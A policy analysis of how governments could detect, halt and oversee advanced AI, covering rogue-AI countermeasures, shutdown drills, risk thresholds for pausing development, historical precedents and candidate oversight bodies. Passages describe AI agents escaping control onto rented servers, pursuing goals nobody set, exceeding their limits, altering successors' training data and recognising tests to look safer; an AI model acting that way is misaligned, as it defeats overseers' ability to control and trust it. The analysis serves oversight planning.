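In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, studied the extreme case of a rogue AI system that had spread around the world. He considered three ways to fight it: shutting down the internet, sending specialised AI tools after it, and destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth. None looked reliable. The internet has no single off switch, the AI tools might themselves escape control, and the nuclear explosions would cause enormous damage and could start a war.

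In a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, players took the roles of senior American national security officials facing cyberattacks by AI systems whose origin was unclear. They concentrated on finding out who was responsible, because they would respond differently to a hostile state, a terrorist group and a system acting on its own. The July breach shows that identifying the source can take days. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), also from RAND, found that governments and developers lacked a shared framework for responding, and recommended agreeing in advance on warning signs and on how to escalate and contain an incident.

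Apollo Research puts more weight on prevention. Stix and colleagues recommend controlling three things before a system goes into use: the setting it works in, the tools it can reach and the actions it is allowed to take. This is sensible, because an agent without internet access cannot spread to rented servers. But the *Playbook* offers less help to officials once prevention has failed.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran two exercises with AI companies in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. The exercises and the guide dealt mainly with hackers attacking or misusing AI systems. A plan for an AI agent acting on its own would also have to settle who can order a shutdown, how responders would confirm that every copy was gone, and what they would ask another country to do if copies were running there.

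### Timing a shutdown

The public record already contains some times, but they come from different companies and kinds of event.

| Step | Best public figure |
|---|---|
| Monitoring system flags an agent | Within 15 minutes, in one OpenAI incident |
| A person starts reviewing the alert | 3 minutes later |
| The developer ends the run | About two and a half hours after that |
| Officials turn an outside warning into a legal order | About a day, in the Fable case |
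| The company removes a model from public use after the order | Under 5 hours |
| A company ends all internal use | Unknown |
| A cloud provider cuts off a developer that does not cooperate | Unknown |
| The government lifts a disputed order | 18 days |

Officials could fill the gaps with a drill. They would agree the terms with a developer, then call for a shutdown at a time its operators did not expect. In the simplest version, the company would halt a large group of research agents and a training run, and observers would record how long each took to stop. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they might lose some hours of computing in a pause but not the whole run.

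A harder version would ask the cloud provider to cut off the work without help from the developer's staff. A third version would place a harmless program on rented computers at several companies, some abroad, to stand in for an escaped agent. Responders would have to find and remove every copy, and the organisers would know how many they missed.

Government lawyers also need to rehearse. They could draft orders to stop a training run, internal use of a model and a public release, and name the statute behind each. Retired judges could then hear challenges to the orders. If the lawyers could find no statute for stopping training or internal use, the administration could no longer claim that its existing tools were enough to deal with a loss of control.

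Good drill results would help the administration's case. If developers could stop everything within minutes, and cloud providers could do so within an hour without the developers' help, a new law would matter mainly for companies that refused to cooperate. If nobody knew who had the authority to give the order, or the responders missed several copies, Congress would have stronger grounds to act. The Super Intelligence Force has access to a Pentagon official, the intelligence agencies and the six companies, so it could run the first drill before its recommendations are due in February.

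## Weighing promised benefits against catastrophe

A leader who can stop an AI programme still has to decide whether to do so. President Trump thinks slowing down would reduce the country's growth and lose its lead over China. People who want to slow down think AI could cause a catastrophe nobody could undo. Both positions depend on how much risk a given gain is worth, but neither side usually states a figure.

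### The simplest rule

Suppose that going ahead brings a gain, G, if all goes well and a loss, L, if there is a catastrophe, and that stopping brings nothing. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the average result of going ahead is (1 − p) × G − p × L. This is above zero only when:

p < G / (G + L)

If a catastrophe would be 200 times as bad as success would be good, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is 1 in 201, or about 0.5 per cent. A leader who puts the risk at 1 per cent should therefore stop.

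A safety test can reverse that decision. With the hypothetical test used earlier, which catches 60 per cent of dangerous models, a clean result lowers a 1 per cent risk to 0.45 per cent, so the leader should go ahead. If the test caught only 50 per cent, a clean result would lower the risk to 0.56 per cent, and the leader should still stop. The decision changes when the test catches about 55 per cent of dangerous models. A small blind trial would be too imprecise to show whether a test is above or below that level.

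The decision is just as sensitive to the size of the loss. If a catastrophe were at least 223 times as bad as success would be good, a clean result from the better test would no longer justify going ahead.

Nobody can measure that ratio, but the value governments already place on a life gives a rough idea of it. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $3,400 trillion. A ratio of 200 implies a gain of $17 trillion, a little over half a year of American economic output. If AI doubled output for 20 years, as an optimist might expect, the gain would be about $600 trillion and the limit would be 15 per cent.

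The optimist's figure is based on the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people who are already much richer, and it leaves out lives outside the United States. But it shows how two leaders who agree on the risk could make different decisions.

Counting people not yet born would make the loss far larger and push the limit towards zero. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

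A limit on the risk from each model release can still allow a large total risk. If developers released 60 models over five years, each with an independent 0.45 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 24 per cent. A leader therefore needs a limit for the whole period as well as one for each model.

### If a rival goes ahead

The simple rule assumes that nothing happens if the leader stops. Supporters of going ahead reply that China would continue. Suppose that a rival's programme carries the same 1 per cent risk and would bring the leader's country no benefit if it succeeded.

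Going ahead then has an average result of about −1 (0.99 from the likely gain minus 2 from the possible catastrophe). Stopping has an average result of −2 times the chance that the rival goes ahead, so going ahead is the less bad choice once that chance exceeds about 50 per cent.

The argument for building a high-risk AI system before a rival does works only if the leader's own programme keeps the rival from going ahead. If the rival builds its system either way, the leader's programme adds a second risk to the first. The programme would have to lower the rival's chance of going ahead by about 50 percentage points to be worth its own risk.

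| What the leader assumes | How likely the rival must be to proceed before going ahead is the better choice |
|---|---|
| The leader's programme keeps the rival out, and both programmes carry a 1% risk | More than about 50% |
| It keeps the rival out, and the rival's programme carries a 3% risk | More than about 17% |
| It keeps the rival out, and the rival's programme carries a 0.5% risk | Stopping is always better |
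| It keeps the rival out, and the rival's success would hurt as much as the leader's own success would help | More than about 34% |
| It only halves the rival's chance of proceeding | Stopping is always better |
| The rival proceeds either way | Stopping is always better |

There is little evidence that an American programme would keep China from following. The Manhattan Project did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and despite America's lead in AI, Chinese open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leading programme could therefore make a rival's programme more likely, through imitation, theft or alarm.

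Competition can also make each programme riskier. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can skimp on safety to get ahead. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams, and it can grow when teams know more about each other's progress.

The country that finished first might still protect itself in other ways. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones. Such defences would reduce the harm a rival could do even if its programme continued, which makes the argument for racing somewhat stronger. But the leading country would need some reason to think those defences would work against a system its developer could not control.

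The race argument is also weaker against a delay than against a permanent stop. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. If that is right, the United States could delay for a few weeks without losing its lead.

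### Growth against existential risk

Economists have tried to work out how long a society should accept a dangerous technology that makes it richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines that AI makes people's consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity. In this scenario, society can stop using AI at any time and keep the wealth it has gained.

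In Jones's model, AI development should continue as long as a year's growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Jones initially values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. A 10 per cent rise in consumption outweighs a 1 per cent risk of death while that multiple is below ten. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the multiple rises and eventually reaches ten.

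The answer depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption:

- If doubling someone's consumption always makes them better off by the same amount, the multiple rises by 0.1 a year. Society should use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times higher and humanity has had a one in three chance of dying out.
- If extra consumption loses its appeal faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after about four and a half years. Consumption is then 57 per cent higher, and the accumulated risk is about 4 per cent.

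SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that Jones's early rough calculations surprised him. They implied that a one in three chance of extinction could be acceptable, which is far above any limit a regulator would accept. The figure comes from a standard assumption about how people value money.

Medical progress makes people more willing to accept risk. In a second version, AI also lengthens lives. If it halves a yearly death rate of 1 per cent, and people discount the future by 1 per cent a year, the value of a person's remaining life rises by a third. A selfish person would then accept a one-off risk of up to 25 per cent. This is the most troubling result for anyone who wants to stop AI, because the risk and the benefit are both measured in lives, so the result does not depend on how much people value extra wealth.

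But both versions leave out the choice most leaders face, which is whether to wait. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause and allows the economy to grow without AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks. The post's results, updated in August 2025 to correct a coding error, include cases in which some pause is the best choice.

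The models also assume a decision-maker who acts for everyone, which Markus' Academy (2025), an online lecture series at Princeton, calls a "social planner". A president represents one country, and would impose the risk on billions of people who cannot vote in its elections and might receive little of the gain.

Jones later asked how much it would be worth paying to reduce the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger were spread over 20 years, that could justify spending about 5 per cent of national output each year, depending on how well the spending worked. In an early version of the paper, Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

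In most of the cases Jones considered, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year was justified without counting future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion. The budget the Institute for Progress wants for CAISSI is thousands of times smaller, although companies' own safety research would count towards his total.

### Limits on risk

A government could also set a ceiling on risk without estimating the benefits. The AI Futures Project suggests that no frontier company should cause more than a 1 per cent existential risk in any month, with outside assessors judging the risk. A company that stayed at the ceiling for a year would create a cumulative risk of about 11 per cent.

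That ceiling is very high by the standards of other industries. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it was above 1 in 5,000 a year. A year at the AI ceiling carries a risk more than 500 times as high, and of a much worse event. The AI Futures Project would reply that its ceiling is an improvement, because its worked example puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 per cent if companies develop advanced AI at full speed.

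It is harder to establish whether a company is below 1 per cent. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI argued that risk thresholds were the more principled way to decide, but that risk estimates were too unreliable to use directly. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which testers can check more easily.

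Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examined whether a government could promise both a risk ceiling and a limit on delay. He models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. Using the AI Futures Project's judgements, he works through the problem in this order:

1. Without protection, the final model's monthly risk is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times.
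2. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 months of delay, so the company has 30 months.
4. Safety research therefore has to be at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive, no policy can keep both promises.

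Gan would prefer that the company work only on safety first, then follow its original development schedule. The company can do this because its computing power keeps growing while it waits. In his scenario, computing power quadruples each year, so a company that started development a year late could match its original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half.

At the lowest productivity of safety research for which this approach works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose the least when the company works only on safety for seven and a half months. They then lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value.

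These figures show that a delay could be well worthwhile if the danger is large and safety research works, but they are much weaker evidence that either is true. Nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes, and even 8 per cent is about 16 times the limit in the simple rule. Gan also treats the rival only as a deadline, so his model cannot show how China would respond.

### How officials decided before

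Governments have already had to decide whether to allow work with a small chance of enormous harm. Their procedures are a better guide for overseeing AI than their numbers, because scientists understood those hazards better than anyone understands advanced AI.

#### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether an explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

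In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance was above about three in a million. Under the simple rule, that limit implies he thought the loss was more than 300,000 times the gain, even with Nazi Germany as a possible rival. Hans Bethe, who did some of the early calculations, later denied that the scientists had ever found a real probability of disaster.

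The calculations compared the energy a burning region of air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose as radiation. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists concluded that the loss would always be greater. At its closest, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain, and the report recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The report appeared a year after the first bomb test in July 1945, where James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

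The scientists asked the right question early and answered it with a physical calculation that others could check. But a small group inside a secret project made the judgement, and the report came after the decision. AI developers cannot yet offer a comparable calculation, so a president has even more reason to insist on a written assessment before deciding.

#### Nuclear material in space

President Carter required written assessments for some federal work in Presidential Directive NSC-25, which the Jimmy Carter Library dates to 14 December 1977. The directive covered launches of nuclear systems into space and experiments that could cause large-scale environmental harm. It also covered experiments likely to cause public alarm about major, lasting damage, even if the agency thought the alarm unfounded. The agency had to assess the possible effects and send the case to the president's science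 adviser, and the president decided the most serious cases.

For spacecraft carrying nuclear material, a panel from several agencies reviewed the sponsor's safety analysis. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paper, the White House science office agreed with Congress's auditors in January 1978 that the NRC should take part in these reviews. In 1997 the White House used this procedure to approve Cassini, a Saturn probe carrying about 33 kilograms of plutonium.

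President Trump replaced the rules for launching nuclear systems into space in his first term. Under the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019), the chance of an accident that exposes any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation, about 40 years of an average American's exposure, should be no more than 1 in 100,000. If the chance is 1 in a million or more, the president has to authorise the launch. These requests go through the White House science office and the national security adviser, according to SpaceNews.

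President Trump has therefore already accepted a system in which officials estimate a risk, compare it with a preset limit and send the worst cases to him. The limit for serious radiation exposure is 500 times stricter than the simple rule's 0.5 per cent. A similar order for AI could require a written assessment by the developer, an independent review and a decision by the president whenever a model crossed a set threshold. However, engineers can estimate the chance of a launch failure from past launches, while AI reviewers would have to use judgement or a capability threshold.

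#### Research on dangerous viruses

On 17 October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for new experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The government then commissioned an analysis of risks and benefits, and an expert advisory board made recommendations in May 2016. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new review process for such experiments was in place.

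The government stopped the work before it had a reliable estimate of the risk, and used the time to get one. But the pause lasted more than three years and restricted only research that depended on federal money. Three years is several times the estimated American lead in AI, and most AI developers don't need federal grants. President Trump used the same kind of power in May 2025, when he suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.

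### Amodei's extra year and Trump's refusal

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower AI development because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face breach showed that a group of agents could pursue a goal their developer never set. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

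He argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how an advanced system might deceive or resist people, but that researchers could now learn a great deal. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities.

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown days after CEOs called for one. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and described people asking for a slowdown as a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) reports his view that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". On 29 September he said AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that there would probably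 be no second place, according to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*.

Amodei and the president agree on more than this suggests. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build it first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter controls on chips for China so that a slowdown does not let Beijing get ahead. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling his own company's six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

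Trump and Amodei disagree mainly about whether the United States can risk a delay. In Trump's favour, Chinese officials have shown little interest in slowing down on American terms. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The AI Futures Project also thinks a rival would need one year to catch up with a leader that had halted, which is less than the extra two years. Catching up would take longer under Amodei's proposal because he is asking companies to slow down rather than halt, but he probably needs either China's cooperation or very effective chip controls for the second year.

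Trump's statement on the same day that the United States was "leading by a lot" counts against his position, because a large lead is a reason to think the country could delay without falling behind. He has also not said how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. If he thinks the chance is negligible, he doesn't need an argument about China to support his position. If he thinks it is 1 per cent or more, he needs to show that American progress would keep China from taking the same risk.

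Amodei's position also has gaps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would show whether China is his main objection to a pause or whether he would want to continue anyway. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a coordinated slowdown, which would protect the companies already ahead.

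Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the risk. The simple rule treats the risk as fixed, but it is easy to extend to the choice of whether to wait. Waiting is worthwhile when the fall in risk, multiplied by G + L, exceeds the gain lost by waiting.

In the optimist's example, in which AI doubles American output for 20 years, a year's delay costs about $30 trillion and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. That is three-quarters of the risk for someone who puts it at 1 per cent, but less than a twentieth for someone who puts it at 20 per cent. This is why people can find the same proposal either obviously sensible or far too expensive.

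### What would settle it

The most useful missing figure is how much risk a month of extra safety work removes. Anthropic's six-week delay could provide a first estimate. Independent evaluators could run the same simulated tasks on the company's model before and after the delay and count how often the model exceeded its limits each time.

As a rough benchmark, a company in Gan's scenario can keep both promises only if each halving of the risk takes no more than about five months. At that rate, six weeks of work would cut the number of breaches by about 17 per cent, and at the faster rate he assumes, by about 28 per cent. These figures assume that the company puts all its computing power into safety, so a smaller fall would not prove that delay is useless. The rate of breaches in a test is also only a rough stand-in for the risk of catastrophe, and a model that recognised the test could make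 the improvement look larger than it was. But several delays with no measurable fall in breaches would seriously weaken Amodei's case.

Officials also need to know how China responds to American delays. UK AISI could measure the gap between American and Chinese models before and after each one. If a six-week delay narrowed the gap by about six weeks, Trump's argument would be stronger. If the gap stayed the same, that would suggest that Chinese developers depend partly on following American ones, and a delay would do less harm than he fears. Public models would show only part of the gap, so intelligence agencies would have to estimate what Chinese companies use internally. The incident hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September could help show whether China was willing to exchange information about dangerous programmes.

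The president could test his own position more quickly by asking the head of the NSA, an independent evaluator and a sceptic such as Sacks to write separate estimates before the next major release. Each would estimate the chance of catastrophe, the size of the loss, the likely gain and the chance that China would go ahead regardless. His staff could then calculate which estimates would have to change to reverse the decision. If every plausible set of estimates led to the same decision, the argument over values would not matter for that release. If the decision depended on one estimate, such as the chance that an American delay would change what China did, officials would know what to investigate first.

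## Where oversight should sit in government

Any estimate that reaches a president comes from an office with its own interests. A department that promotes exports may see a delay mainly as lost sales, while a spy agency may see a dangerous model partly as a useful tool. The last dispute is about which bodies should receive developers' information, judge it, and decide what to do.

Six criteria help to compare the candidates:

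- *Technical skill.* Its staff can test a frontier model and understand the result.
- *Access.* It can see models, logs and internal use before release.
- *Independence.* It can deliver bad news without losing its budget or its staff.
- *Authority.* It can order a halt, or quickly reach someone who can.
- *Secrecy.* It can protect intelligence and trade secrets.
- *Survival.* It will still exist after the next election.

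Some of the qualities a government might want in an oversight body conflict. Companies share information more readily with a body that cannot punish them, so giving a testing centre legal authority may make them less open with it. Secrecy protects intelligence sources, but it stops outsiders from checking whether a body is independent.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump assigned the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, so that the United States keeps its lead and protects Americans' interests. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It cannot issue orders to a company, but its members can use the powers of the agencies they run.

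Its four leaders come from law and business, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Jay Clayton, the chair, is a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission and former federal prosecutor. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and that David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

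The Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 for a term of 120 days, which ends on about 12 February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* and Stan describe how the leaders divided the work:

| Subject | Who leads |
|---|---|
| Putting the Accord into practice | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
| Incident reporting and response | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
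| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |
| Study of AI risks | Sacks, with the president's science advisers |

The risk study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability", which is the closest of the three to loss of control. The Force will send its own report to President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The charter requires that report to also consider civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation.

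The arrangement gives the Force direct access to the president, the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, which no testing centre has. The Force could quickly settle a disagreement between departments. The choice of Sacks to lead the risk study is harder to defend, because he has spent much of the year arguing that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated. The president would probably listen if Sacks concluded that the danger was serious, but few critics would believe him if he concluded that it was small.

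Michael has a conflict of interest too. He is designing the system that will warn the government about dangerous models, while his regular job is to keep the American military, a major customer of those models, technologically ahead. Although customers have reasons to want reliable products, a warning that would take a model out of military use would go to an official who wants the military to have it.

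The Force's short term is also a problem. The companies that signed the Accord aim to hold board meetings on compliance by 31 January, which would leave the Force 12 days to consider the results before its term ends. President Trump could extend it, but a later president could just as easily drop it. Representative Lori Trahan has criticized it for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Clayton himself cites the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, but Congress created both bodies by law and gave them the power to make rules and examine firms, which his task force lacks.

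Clayton told CNBC that the government would pursue wrongdoing through the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases, recommend priorities and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges.

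That coordination could stop two prosecutors' offices from pursuing the same company in conflicting ways. It also gives senior political appointees early notice of every sensitive case. The task force's stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies that break the law, but an AI agent could exceed its limits inside a company without anyone committing a crime.

### The NSA and the Commerce Department

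The agencies with technical staff are the NSA, which sets the classified threshold for covered frontier models, and the Commerce Department, which controls exports and houses CAISSI.

The NSA meets the secrecy criterion better than any other candidate. It also has skilled hackers and continues from one administration to the next. But it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a model that is very good at hacking is both a threat and an asset to it. Its expertise also covers only part of the problem. For example, dealing with an agent that quietly alters its successor's training data takes expertise in AI research more than in codebreaking.

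Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that putting Clayton and Michael in charge frames model safety as a national security matter, to be handled discreetly and in secret. He fears this framing will overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The government's statement after the 3 December meeting with the Accord's signatories is a small example of the difficulty. CNA reports that it repeated an official assessment that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be correct, but the statement, as reported, did not name the agency that made the assessment or give reasons that an outside cryptographer could check.

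### CAISSI's condition

CAISI should be the obvious home for technical judgement because it is the only civilian body in the US government set up to test frontier models, but its leadership has been unstable this year. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has been acting director since then.

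The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Legislators and foreign allies most need these findings from the government's own testers. The government still publishes advice to developers. The centre's staff helped write the October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), and on 2 November NIST published a report on AI incident management, drawn from a May workshop with more than 400 participants (NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)).

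Published figures for the centre's budget differ. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. A commentary by Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin in the Slovenian newspaper Delo gives $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for the British institute. Neither source breaks down its figure. The lower figure may count only the centre's own allocation, while the higher may include money from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, but that is a guess.

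The difference matters little in practice, because by either figure the British institute's budget is roughly six to eight times as large, and even $15 million is less than a fifth of what the Institute for Progress recommends. Lee and Hedlin cite Stanford's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from Britain. If CAISSI spent its whole budget testing the American models, it would have between $170,000 and $250,000 for each.

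In the autumn, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

Critics see this as political capture and worry that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass an industry the president has trusted to police itself. The end of public reports makes this worry more serious, because outsiders could not compare the testers' findings with officials' later statements. The dismissal of a director within days would also give staff a reason to be careful.

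Others think the centre could gain influence. A small office inside a department whose job is to promote business has little chance of reaching the president, and a line to the White House might bring it attention and money. There was some evidence for this in the summer, when the government forced Anthropic's models offline and relied on the centre's testers to help decide when the fixes were good enough.

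Either reading could be right, depending mostly on how formal the reporting is. A reporting line set out in law, with a duty to publish at least a summary of each evaluation, would give the centre influence and make it difficult to suppress a finding. An informal one leaves no record of what the testers said or who asked them to change it. Congressional auditors with clearance could check for suppressed or altered findings by comparing what the centre wrote over the past year with what the White House received.

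More money would not settle what the centre is for. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights non-profit, asks what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them, while a government tester with legal rights would not have that problem. CAISSI has no such rights. There is also no agreed standard method yet for checking every step an agent takes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, says that older tests looked only at whether an agent finished its task, such as booking the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake along the way.

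### Britain, the European Union and China

UK AISI has the strongest record on skill and openness. It is part of the government's science and technology department and publishes much of what it finds, including embarrassing incidents in its own tests. A Conservative government created it in 2023, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it, changing its name and emphasis from safety to security. But it depends on companies' consent, and most of those companies are American. A minister who received an alarming report from AISI would have almost no legal power to act on it.

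The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office defined tasks and gives the European Commission, which the office is part of, legal powers over models on the European market. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a risky model. This legal basis makes the office harder to undo after a single election. But the office is far from the developers and from secret intelligence, which mostly stays with national governments. Another weakness is that the Commission also wants to attract AI investment to Europe.

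China's government has plenty of authority over AI, but no single agency holds it. Lee and Hedlin explain that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry ministry, the science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (which plans the economy) and other agencies share oversight. Some of these agencies lack technical capacity. Many of the people with the most expertise work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal logs. The government has sent officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the planning commission into AI companies to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models.

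Lee and Hedlin want China to divide the work more clearly, with the Cyberspace Administration setting safety expectations and reporting rules, technical bodies developing the tests, and the planning commission weighing the effects on investment. They also suggest that Beijing carry out its own review, like the one the Super Intelligence Force is doing. This matters to Washington because the usefulness of the incident channel the two countries agreed on in September depends on the information each government can get from its own companies.

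| Body | Technical skill | Access to models | Independence | Authority | Secrecy | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Borrowed from agencies | Through companies' cooperation | Low; reports to the president | None of its own | High | Term ends in February 2027 |
| CAISSI | Good, but very small | By consent | In doubt | None | Moderate | Two renamings since 2025 |
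| NSA | High in hacking | By consent | Low; also uses such tools | Sets a threshold; cannot halt a model | Highest | High |
| UK AISI | High | By consent | Moderate; publishes its findings | None | Fairly high | Outlasted one change of government |
| EU AI Office | Growing | Legal right, mainly for models on the market | Moderate; part of the Commission | Strong for models on the market | Lower | High; set in law |
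| Chinese agencies | Uneven | Broad in principle | None from the Communist Party | Strong but scattered | High | High |

### An independent agency or a Senate committee

The Brennan Center's proposed independent authority would try to combine the British institute's skill with the Commission's legal powers. Congress could give it leaders from both parties with fixed terms, a right to inspect internal use, and a duty to publish reasons for its decisions. It could also charge the companies it regulates, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does to recover most of its budget. If the five or so largest AI developers shared a budget of $84 million, each would pay about $17 million a year, or at most about a third of one per cent of the $5 billion in revenue that puts a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Companies that pay for a regulator may expect leniency, so Congress would need to set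 the fees by law.

Fixed terms protect regulators from dismissal less than they appear to. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed their removal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. An independent agency would also take years to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more. Halting a company's main work affects the economy and relations with China, and voters may reasonably expect an elected leader to answer for those consequences.

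A quicker option is to separate assessing models from deciding whether to stop them. Congress could give CAISI, which would assess them, a director with a fixed term, a proper budget, the right to brief the president directly and a duty to report to both parties' leaders in Congress. A politically accountable official could keep the power to stop a model, subject to review by a judge. That official could still ignore CAISI's findings, but would have to do so on the record.

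The Senate could also create a committee on AI by passing a resolution, which doesn't need the House's approval or the president's signature, whereas a new agency would need a law that President Trump could veto. Starting in January, after the November elections, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who can usually issue subpoenas. Individual members have so far had little success getting records from OpenAI by asking.

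Several Senate committees, including Commerce, Armed Services and Intelligence, now share AI oversight, so none sees all of it. The Senate faced a similar problem with espionage, and in 1976 it set up a select committee on intelligence, with some members drawn from other committees and staff cleared to read classified material. An AI committee set up the same way could follow an incident from a company's servers to the Pentagon.

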